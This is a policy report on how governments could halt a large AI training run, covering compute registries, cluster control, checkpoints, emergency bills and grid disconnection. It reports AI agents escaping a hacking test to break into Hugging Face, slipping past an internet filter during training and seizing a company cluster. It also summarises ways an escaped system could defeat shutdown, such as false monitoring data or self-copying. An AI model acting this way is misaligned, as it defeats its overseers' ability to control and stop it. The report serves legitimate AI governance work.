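# Compute registries and location verification for halting a large AI training run

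## What is a large training run, and what does it take to stop one?

A compute registry is an official record of large clusters of AI chips, who controls them and where they are. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its holder says it is. Researchers have proposed both for several purposes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, suggested an international chip registry to give governments a better view of AI development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discussed location checks mainly as a way to support export controls. Both proposals rely on chips being physical objects that a government can count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied and spread around the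 world.

A government might also want these tools for the narrower job of stopping one developer from finishing a particular AI model. It may not need them if the developer is well known and obeys the law, since a letter telling it to stop may be enough. But somebody has to find the chips if the developer stalls, or if nobody outside knows whose chips are training the model.

### Chips, clusters and operations

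The AI models behind ChatGPT and Claude are very long lists of numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers until the model does well on data, and a training run is one continuous effort to do this, though the developer may pause and resume it. Each addition or multiplication along the way is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of them measures the size of the run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent training of the most advanced models at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch also finds that the computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so larger runs of undisclosed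 size have very likely happened since.

Developers do this work on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A single accelerator is far too slow, so tens of thousands share the same job and exchange results over fast links. A set of accelerators linked in this way is called a cluster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the standard building block, an Nvidia cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 accelerators. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre.

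Distance slows a training run even inside one cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranges about 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator). A cluster of that size inevitably spans several buildings, and the delay between accelerators in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a cabinet. Meta therefore puts GPUs that must exchange data constantly into groups of a few thousand, keeps each group inside one building, and combines the groups' results across buildings. Developers can also spread a run across several campuses, and according to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind has already trained models this way.

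The stages of training use hardware differently. In pre-training, the whole cluster works on one job, and the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In the reinforcement learning that usually follows, the model attempts tasks, other software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a setup with three separate clusters, one to generate attempts, one to score them and one to train. The generating machines do much the same work as machines that answer paying customers. An order that covers only the training cluster would stop the parameters from changing, but an official who tried to recognise the run by what the hardware was doing could easily overlook the other two clusters.

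### How long a run takes and how much power it draws

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size above which US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report to the federal government. Suppose the developer has 100,000 H100s and gets 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second out of each:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

The useful rate is well below the chip's theoretical peak. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the H100's peak as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in a low-precision 8-bit number format, about five times the figure used here. The useful rate is lower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and because some of the arithmetic needs slower, more precise formats.

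The closest real comparison for the example run's power draw is Colossus 1, the Memphis site where xAI trained Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, meaning its chips together had the same computing speed as 100,000 H100s. xAI reportedly built the site in 122 days, and Ostrovsky gives 140 megawatts (MW) for the data centre that xAI brought online in that time. The example run would therefore draw roughly 140 MW for a month, which is a little over a sixth of San Diego's average demand. This works out to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and networking.

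By late 2026 sites had grown roughly tenfold. The largest that Epoch AI knew of at the end of November were these, with users as Epoch lists them:

| Site | Owner | Users | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Power capacity of the computers (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor (coding software), Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
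| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and they go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first by power and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch believes about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. For comparison outside the United States, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

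A single job using all of Colossus 2 at the efficiency assumed above would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Real jobs would take longer, because larger clusters lose more time to breakdowns and a site of that size normally runs many jobs at once. Still, if the legal threshold stays at 10^26, a government that learns of a run when it starts may have days to act rather than a month. The runs that worry people most will probably be much bigger. One ten times the size of Grok 4 would occupy the whole site for about 98 days.

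### Checkpoints

Large training runs break down often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Training usually requires every GPU to be working, so each failure halts the whole run for up to 10 minutes.

Developers prepare for failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which the run can resume. According to *MoFa* (2025), a checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the internal state of the procedure that adjusts them, and the seeds of the random-number generators. In a worked example with 512 GPUs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving a checkpoint every five to ten minutes, first to local disks and then to shared storage. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also sends full checkpoints to remote storage, because a failure can take down the whole cluster.

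Stopping a run is technically easy. Runs on large clusters stop by accident many times a day and lose a few minutes of work. Keeping a run stopped is harder. Recovery software restarts a failed job automatically unless someone disables the software, and anyone with a checkpoint and enough machines can continue the run in the same building or elsewhere.

A partial shutdown might slow a run without ending it. When a GPU fails, Meta's newer method takes only that GPU's group offline while the other groups go on training. In Meta's tests at about 98,000 GPUs, this raised productive time from 44% to 80%. Meta designed the method for broken memory chips, but it would work equally well if an official cut the power to one building out of four.

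### Who can switch off what

At Prometheus, Meta develops the campus, owns the chips and uses them. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the computers and OpenAI uses them. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. The owner and the user are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power.

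The developer can stop a training run most precisely, because it can end that one job with a command and leave everything else running. It is also the only party sure to know which job is which, and it normally controls the checkpoints. The tenant is whoever rents the machines, usually the developer itself but sometimes a go-between. A tenant can end its own jobs and hand the machines back, but it doesn't control the building.

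A cloud provider, which rents out machines, can lock a tenant out, shut down every machine rented in that tenant's name and cut their network connections without knowing what the tenant was computing. The cloud provider often owns the chips too. If a separate company owns them, such as one that leases out hardware, ownership alone doesn't enable it to shut them down. It also needs staff on the site or a contract that obliges someone else to act.

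The data-centre operator runs the building, including its power and cooling, and can cut electricity to a cabinet, a hall or the whole site. This works whatever the software is doing, but cutting power to a hall also stops the work of every other customer in it.

The electricity supplier can disconnect the site from the grid, but a site with its own generators may be able to keep running. Abilene was designed to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators. Backup generators can often carry a site's full load, though Epoch finds that this is becoming less true of the largest sites. Under US air-pollution rules, a gigawatt site could in practice run on diesel for only a few hours before its owner needed a major permit, but an operator willing to defy a halt might also ignore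 the permit requirement.

A cluster's controller is whoever can decide what it does, which may be the owner, the operator or the tenant. Outsiders often cannot tell which. Epoch says that rental arrangements for data centres are often secret, and that even after fully analysing a site, it sometimes does not know who uses the site or how much of it they use.

### Two policies that resemble a halt

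Withdrawing a released model is a different task from stopping a training run. A finished model is a set of files on many machines that answer users' requests, so a government has to reach everyone who serves it. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone may have a copy. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider it very challenging to prevent a powerful model's use at that stage. They treat restricting training, the use of finished models and later adjustments to them as separate capacities, each with its own tools.

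A ban on new data centres would limit only future capacity. It would not affect the 99 sites in Epoch's database, which together have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, or any run already under way on them. The same is true of the moratorium on chip production that Barnett and colleagues describe. They find it attractive because rival states could easily check that no new advanced chips were being made, without having to find out what anyone was computing. Halting a single run requires knowing what is being computed, at least on the machines involved.

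### The six steps of a halt

Stopping one run, and keeping it stopped, breaks down into six steps.

1. Identify the run. The government has to say which piece of work must stop, in terms that separate it from the developer's other work. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest went to experiments and to models that nobody released, so a run does not stand out merely because a developer's chips are busy.
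2. Find its machines. This means the accelerators and the buildings they stand in, including any separate clusters that generate or score attempts during reinforcement learning.
3. Find someone who can stop them. That person needs a switch that works on those machines and has to be within the government's reach.
4. Order it. The government needs a legal power to give the order and an addressee who will obey.
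5. Confirm that it stopped. If the order covers a single job, the cluster will go on drawing power for other work, and the electricity meter will not settle the question.
6. Prevent resumption. The checkpoints still exist, and so do the machines.

A known developer that cooperates takes care of steps 2 and 3 itself, because it knows where its job is running and can end it. Barnett and colleagues hold that authorities must know where AI hardware is in order to inspect it or shut it down. That is hard to dispute for the coordinated worldwide halt they are writing about, in which governments cannot take each other's word. It is less clearly true of an order to stop one run by one domestic company. The claim is stronger for steps 5 and 6 of such a case, where the government would otherwise depend on the developer's own account of what its machines are doing.

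## Who can order a training run to stop, and can the order be carried out?

In August and September 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its own training without a government order. This followed an incident in July, when its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

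The Press Trust of India reported a second halt. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, where inference means running an existing model. The Associated Press instead attributed this wider pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

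A developer can evidently stop a run when it wants to, and can choose exactly what to stop. OpenAI separated one kind of reinforcement learning from the rest of its work, which an official looking at its data centres could not have done. But nobody tested whether OpenAI would have obeyed an order. The company decided for itself how much to stop and when to resume, and one with a rival close behind might decide differently.

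The incidents also bear on what a legal power should cover, because a model may use tools and reach other computers during reinforcement learning, and so can do harm before it has any customers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since rebuilt its response system, aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could shorten the time between noticing a problem and stopping it, but OpenAI would still control the shutdown.

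### What governments can do today

The closest case so far to a compelled halt came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

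A government can thus use existing law to act quickly against a well-known company. However, the controls restricted access to finished models, and they worked because Anthropic complied. Other emergency laws are poorly suited to stopping a training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for US sanctions, covers dealings in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so it would be an awkward basis for an order to a US company training on US machines.

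*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) concludes that if private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut down an AI system in the United States is through a judge. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went to court in November to hold OpenAI legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That suit concerns harm already done. A court could also order a company to stop training, but the government would have to persuade the judge that an existing law entitled it to the order.

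The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models once they are on the market. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no evident power to stop a training run for a new model.

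### Four American proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it fails, he will be better placed to try again in the next Congress, because Democrats will hold the House majority and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post there.

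The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a much longer bill about the oversight of advanced AI, and Section 8 contains an emergency power. LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two House committees. The bill's supporters disagree about state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Its Democratic co-author Lori Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast reports that the matching bill text has not appeared.

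A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would go much further. Sanders' office announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on building superintelligent AI and a pause on all advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules. No official would need to find that a particular run was dangerous.

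California's plan is a set of recommendations with no legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom released it on 18 November, and the legislature can take up new bills from 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, notes that the state has no such shutdown power today.

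| Proposal | Who gives the order | To whom | Trigger | Penalty | Reaches a model in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a large AI system they offer to others | A serious incident that has already happened outside testing | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day for breaching reporting and assessment duties | Yes |
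| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the law itself; a new agency enforces it | Any person or company | None needed | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Yes |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Major AI developers | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | For the legislature to set | Probably; the legislature would decide |

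### Does the order reach a model still in training?

The Kill Switch Act sets separate tests for a company and its technology. The company must operate a large AI system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The technology must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The month-long example run in the previous section would exceed that threshold at any price above about $1.44 per chip per hour. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it is aimed at systems that companies offer to third parties, but the separate tests allow a broader reading.

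The bill mentions customers only in its test for which companies it covers. OpenAI would presumably meet that test because of the models behind ChatGPT, and an expensive unreleased model could then count as another covered technology. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that Congress meant to cover only systems on sale, and a court might agree. A company that has never sold a model falls outside the bill, whatever it is training.

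The bill also lists what the Secretary may order the company to do: stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the technology down. The list does not mention training. Since an order "may include" these actions, the Secretary could argue that others are allowed too, provided they are proportionate to the incident.

The trigger is a greater obstacle, because the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses, do not count. That may exclude the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. The September incident is a better candidate, because it happened in a training run and the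 agent got around a restriction. But the Secretary cannot act on the fear that a model will be dangerous once it is finished. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies every year, and could then include unreleased models. The bill does not require it to update the definition of an incident.

The FRONTIER Act is much clearer. The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, in whole or in part. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could object that a model in its first days of training does not yet qualify. In the cases that matter most, that objection would soon stop applying. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's, using all of Colossus 2, would pass 10^26 FLOP after about two of its 98 days. The count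 also includes the training of any earlier model the developer is building on, so reinforcement learning on a model already over the limit would be covered from the start.

Proving the danger would be harder. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk must also be present or impending. If the concern is what a model may be able to do in three months, the developer will argue that the risk is not impending.

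The bill would give the Secretary evidence from licensed outside assessors. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The superintelligence bill deliberately covers training, but its permanent ban would be difficult to apply to a single run. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and nobody knows for certain what a half-trained model will be able to do. Their temporary pause avoids this problem by stopping advanced development generally, but their summary gives no computing threshold for "advanced", which officials would need to tell a forbidden run from a permitted one.

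California would require independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The emergency power applies to "models", and CalMatters describes it as a response to companies that refuse to contain systems that go wrong. The legislature could easily write it to include unfinished models. A separate recommendation would target development directly by letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

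### Making the order stick

A fine works only if paying it is worse than stopping. A company that barely meets the Kill Switch Act's revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so a fine of $20 million a day would ruin it. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day. It could defy an order for a full 29-day run for $580 million, and might think the finished model worth the money. The bill also lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue. A lawsuit is probably the stronger threat, since executives who disobey a court can go to jail for contempt. The superintelligence bill makes prison its main threat from the start.

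The Kill Switch Act has the better provisions for confirming a halt. The company must report that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must then check by audit, remote data or on-site inspection. The company must also preserve the model's parameters, which investigators need to find out what went wrong, but the company could use them to resume the run.

The FRONTIER Act deals with resumption more directly by extending an order to any model made by modifying the parameters of the model it names, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. A developer could not avoid the order by loading a checkpoint, training it further and renaming the result. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of it and acts together with them. This could include a cloud provider that keeps the machines running for a tenant after learning of the order.

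The same bill would create a register of developers. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to file a disclosure statement to develop a frontier model, and would be fined $10,000 a day for failing to file. The statement would give the company's offices, its main owners and three contact people. The Secretary could use it to identify whom to serve with an order, but it would not list any data centres.

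### Cutting the electricity

If the developer ignores an order to stop, somebody else has to stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues examined the most drastic method, disconnecting a data centre from the grid, and placed it last in a series of six escalating responses because it is the costliest and least precise. They were writing about finished AI systems that have escaped their operators' control, but the right-hand column below applies the six responses to a training run.

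| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail against an escaped system | What changes for a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | The developer knows about the run, but the government may not |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about | This can contain an agent in training, but the training may continue offline |
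| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control | This normally works if the developer obeys |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | The same problems arise |
| 5. Forced network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, data-centre operator | One missed connection defeats it, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested | This does little against a run inside one campus |
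| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses machines outside the United States | Backup power delays the halt, and checkpoints survive it |

The paper finds that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly within the law. It identifies five ways an attempt could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power on the site, and uncertainty over which institution may act and under which law. The legal problem applies fully to training, because a utility's doubt about its right to disconnect a customer doesn't depend on what the customer is computing.

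The machines used for a large training run are easier to find than those running an escaped AI system. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it. They also warn that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can copy itself to other machines faster than officials can act. A training run on 100,000 chips, however, can move only to another very large cluster.

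Backup power from diesel generators also matters less when stopping a training run than when stopping an agent. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A few extra hours of operation could defeat the purpose of cutting power to an agent that is breaking into hospitals, but a run that needs 98 days gains almost nothing from them. If a site has its own gas turbines and they can carry the whole load, disconnecting it from the grid will not stop the run, and officials would have to cut off the gas or send people in.

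A power cut also leaves the checkpoints intact, so the government would have to keep the site's power off and make sure nobody resumes the run elsewhere.

The paper lists four reasons why the gentler responses might fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to, its own systems may be compromised, or the people in charge may not agree in time that the system is out of control. A hostile AI system could try to bring about all four at once, for example by feeding its operators false monitoring data. For most training runs, the most likely problems are a developer that refuses to act and officials who cannot agree. Fast switches do not solve either problem. An order with a clear legal basis would help with both, and for a run lasting months it need not arrive within the hour. A model that is already attacking other computers during training calls for the faster response the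 paper describes.

Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for settling who decides on a shutdown while neglecting how to carry it out. This criticism is only partly fair to the two July bills. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a working shutdown capability, and the FRONTIER Act would bind those who knowingly help a developer defy an order. But neither bill gives data-centre operators or utilities a procedure to follow when the developer refuses to comply.

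### The case against emergency powers

Critics can fairly object that the triggers are vague. The Kill Switch Act defines loss of control as a large AI system, outside testing, pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that covers a customer-service program that fixates on selling the wrong product. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over something so trivial, but the Secretary also judges what is proportionate. The FRONTIER Act is stricter about final orders, which need a written finding with its factual basis and must state the conditions for lifting them. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must apply them first. But a provisional order, the kind that would stop a run in an emergency, needs only a preliminary basis.

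An administration could also abuse vague powers to threaten a company it dislikes or favour a competitor. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout. The company may also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. California's plan has stronger protections on paper. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could seek a temporary injunction. According to UA.News, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

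The harm from a mistaken order depends on what it stops. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint. If the example run had cost $100 million, a week's interruption would waste about $24 million of computing time, plus whatever the company lost by falling behind its rivals. That is a substantial loss for a false alarm, but small compared with the $1 billion of damage in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe. The comparison favours short orders with quick independent review, but it does not justify a long suspension on weak evidence, because a company that falls several months behind a rival may never catch up.

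Shutting down a model in use can hurt people who had nothing to do with the problem. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would itself cause a disaster. Businesses and public services may come to depend on an AI system, and whoever took control of its switch could turn it off. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and letting them plan for a move to a backup or an older version. The objection is much weaker for stopping a training run, because an unreleased model has no customers.

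Cutting power to Colossus 2 to stop one of the three companies using it would stop all three. An order to the developer avoids this, but it can still affect more people than intended. The June export controls order was limited to foreign nationals, but the company had no way to apply it that narrowly, so every user lost access.

Emergency powers could also make companies more secretive. The public learned of the September pause because OpenAI announced it, and a company that expects disclosure to lead to a shutdown order has a reason to report less. Mandatory reporting is the obvious remedy. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident and the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours, while California's advisers want to cut the state's limit from 15 days to 48 hours. These deadlines help only if someone inside the company recognises the incident and reports it. CalMatters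 reports that California's plan would therefore extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

Supporters think it is more dangerous for the government to have no power to order a stop. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) bases its case on the Hugging Face attack, an awkward example because the bill may not cover it. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one backer argued that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. This gap matters for systems already running on many customers' machines. Companies can almost certainly stop a training run, but US law does not clearly require them to do so when the government asks.

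## When does a halt depend on knowing who controls a cluster and where it is?

How much a government needs to know about clusters depends mostly on who is training the model and whether they cooperate. If a known developer obeys an order to halt, the government may not need a registry. It needs more information if a known developer refuses or cannot act, and still more if it suspects a run but doesn't know whose it is. It needs the most when a run has stopped and someone asks for proof that nobody has resumed it elsewhere.

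### A known developer obeys

The government needs the developer's name and a way to contact it. The developer can find and end its own job, so officials can get the run stopped without knowing where the cluster is.

When Anthropic withdrew two models in June under export controls, the Commerce Department did not have to locate any data centres. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days. A developer has at least as much control over a model it is still training as over one it has deployed.

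In *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the US government could require companies to slow development today "with essentially no further preparation". Their simplest option is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce, for example, by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A reader pointed out on the group's blog that the government has no clear legal power to do this today, but a registry would not supply one.

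Officials might want a cluster's address to confirm that a run has stopped. They could accept the developer's word, backed by penalties for lying. If they want to inspect the machines themselves, the developer can list the locations when it reports that it has complied. A list from one company about one run requires much less information than a national registry. The list might be false, but a developer that submits a false list isn't obeying the order to halt.

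### A known developer refuses or cannot act

If the developer refuses, the government has to turn to a cloud provider or a data-centre operator. It now needs the address of every site the run uses and the name of someone at each site who can shut the machines down, since the run might continue at any site the government misses. It still doesn't need to know about anyone else's clusters.

A developer may also lose the ability to act. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reported in August that OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own computing clusters during the July incident. OpenAI deactivated the model once it found out. If it had failed, officials would have needed to know which building the cluster was in and who else could cut it off.

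For the largest sites, such as Stargate Abilene, the operator and location are often public. For smaller or secret rentals, officials could find them by demanding the developer's contracts and invoices, or by asking the big cloud providers whether the developer is a customer, but this takes time. A three-day search would matter little in a 98-day run, but a 10^26 FLOP run using all of Colossus 2 would finish before the search did. In this case a registry mainly saves time, and how much that matters depends on how long the run has left.

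### A suspected run by an unknown party

If an intelligence agency hears that somebody is training a dangerous model but cannot find out who, the government has nobody to contact. It has to find a cluster large enough for the job, then find out who controls it, and then what it is being used for.

A registry would help officials narrow the search for a training run. They could pick out the clusters large enough for it, ask whoever controls each one to account for its work, and concentrate on those whose answers are unconvincing. But somebody who wants to hide a run has every reason not to register the cluster, so the registry would mostly clear honest companies. That would still leave investigators with fewer places to look, though they would need other methods to find an undeclared cluster.

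A more optimistic 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk repeats a comparison by Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, between a training run and Silk Road, an illegal online market. The US government identified the data centres that hosted Silk Road and forced them to shut it down, and it might halt a training run midway the same way. The comparison works better for shutting down a data centre than for finding it. Investigators could trace the connections that Silk Road had to accept from its customers, whereas a training run needs no customers. However, a large run may be easier to spot in another way, because unlike Silk Road it needs a very big building with a great deal of power.

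Knowing where a cluster is may not reveal who is using it. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A Thai official could have known the data centre's address and owner without knowing that Moonshot was training its best model there. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) describes a US rule, posted on 16 November, that tries to close this gap by requiring chip sellers to find out who will ultimately use the chips.

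### Why an address does not identify a run

Three companies are known to use Colossus 2. The month-long example run, on 100,000 H100s, would use about 7% of the site's computing power. An official who knew only the address could not tell which company to order to halt the run, or which of its jobs to stop. If the run also used a second campus, the address would locate only part of it.

Knowing who owns a large number of chips does not show whether they are being used for a large training run. The company may be spreading them across many small projects, as the Asterisk article points out. The article therefore suggests that anyone with many chips should also register each training run in advance, stating what model they are training and how. The data centre, usually run by a separate company, could file its own report as a check on the developer's.

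Cloud providers could fill in some of the detail without new paperwork. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that they already hold most of the non-confidential information needed to estimate how much computing a customer's work uses and what type of work it is, such as large-scale training or inference. With these estimates, an official at Colossus 2 could probably rule out every job that is too small or only serves customers. If two large training jobs remained, someone would still have to tell the official which was which.

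### Proof that a halted run has not resumed elsewhere

A checkpoint is easy to move. Take a model with one trillion parameters, and assume that its checkpoint needs 14 bytes for each of them. Two bytes could hold the parameter itself. The other twelve could hold the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters: a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages, at four bytes each. The checkpoint then takes up:

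10^12 parameters × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes (TB)

Over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), sending it takes:

14 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

At a quarter of that speed, the transfer would still take only about 75 minutes. Someone could also send just the parameters, which at two bytes each would take under three minutes, and then rebuild the optimiser's state with some loss of progress. The transfer may not be necessary if the developer already keeps a checkpoint in remote storage.

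A government therefore has little hope of proving that no copy exists. It can try to show that no cluster capable of continuing the run is doing so. That requires a complete inventory of such clusters and some knowledge of what each one is computing.

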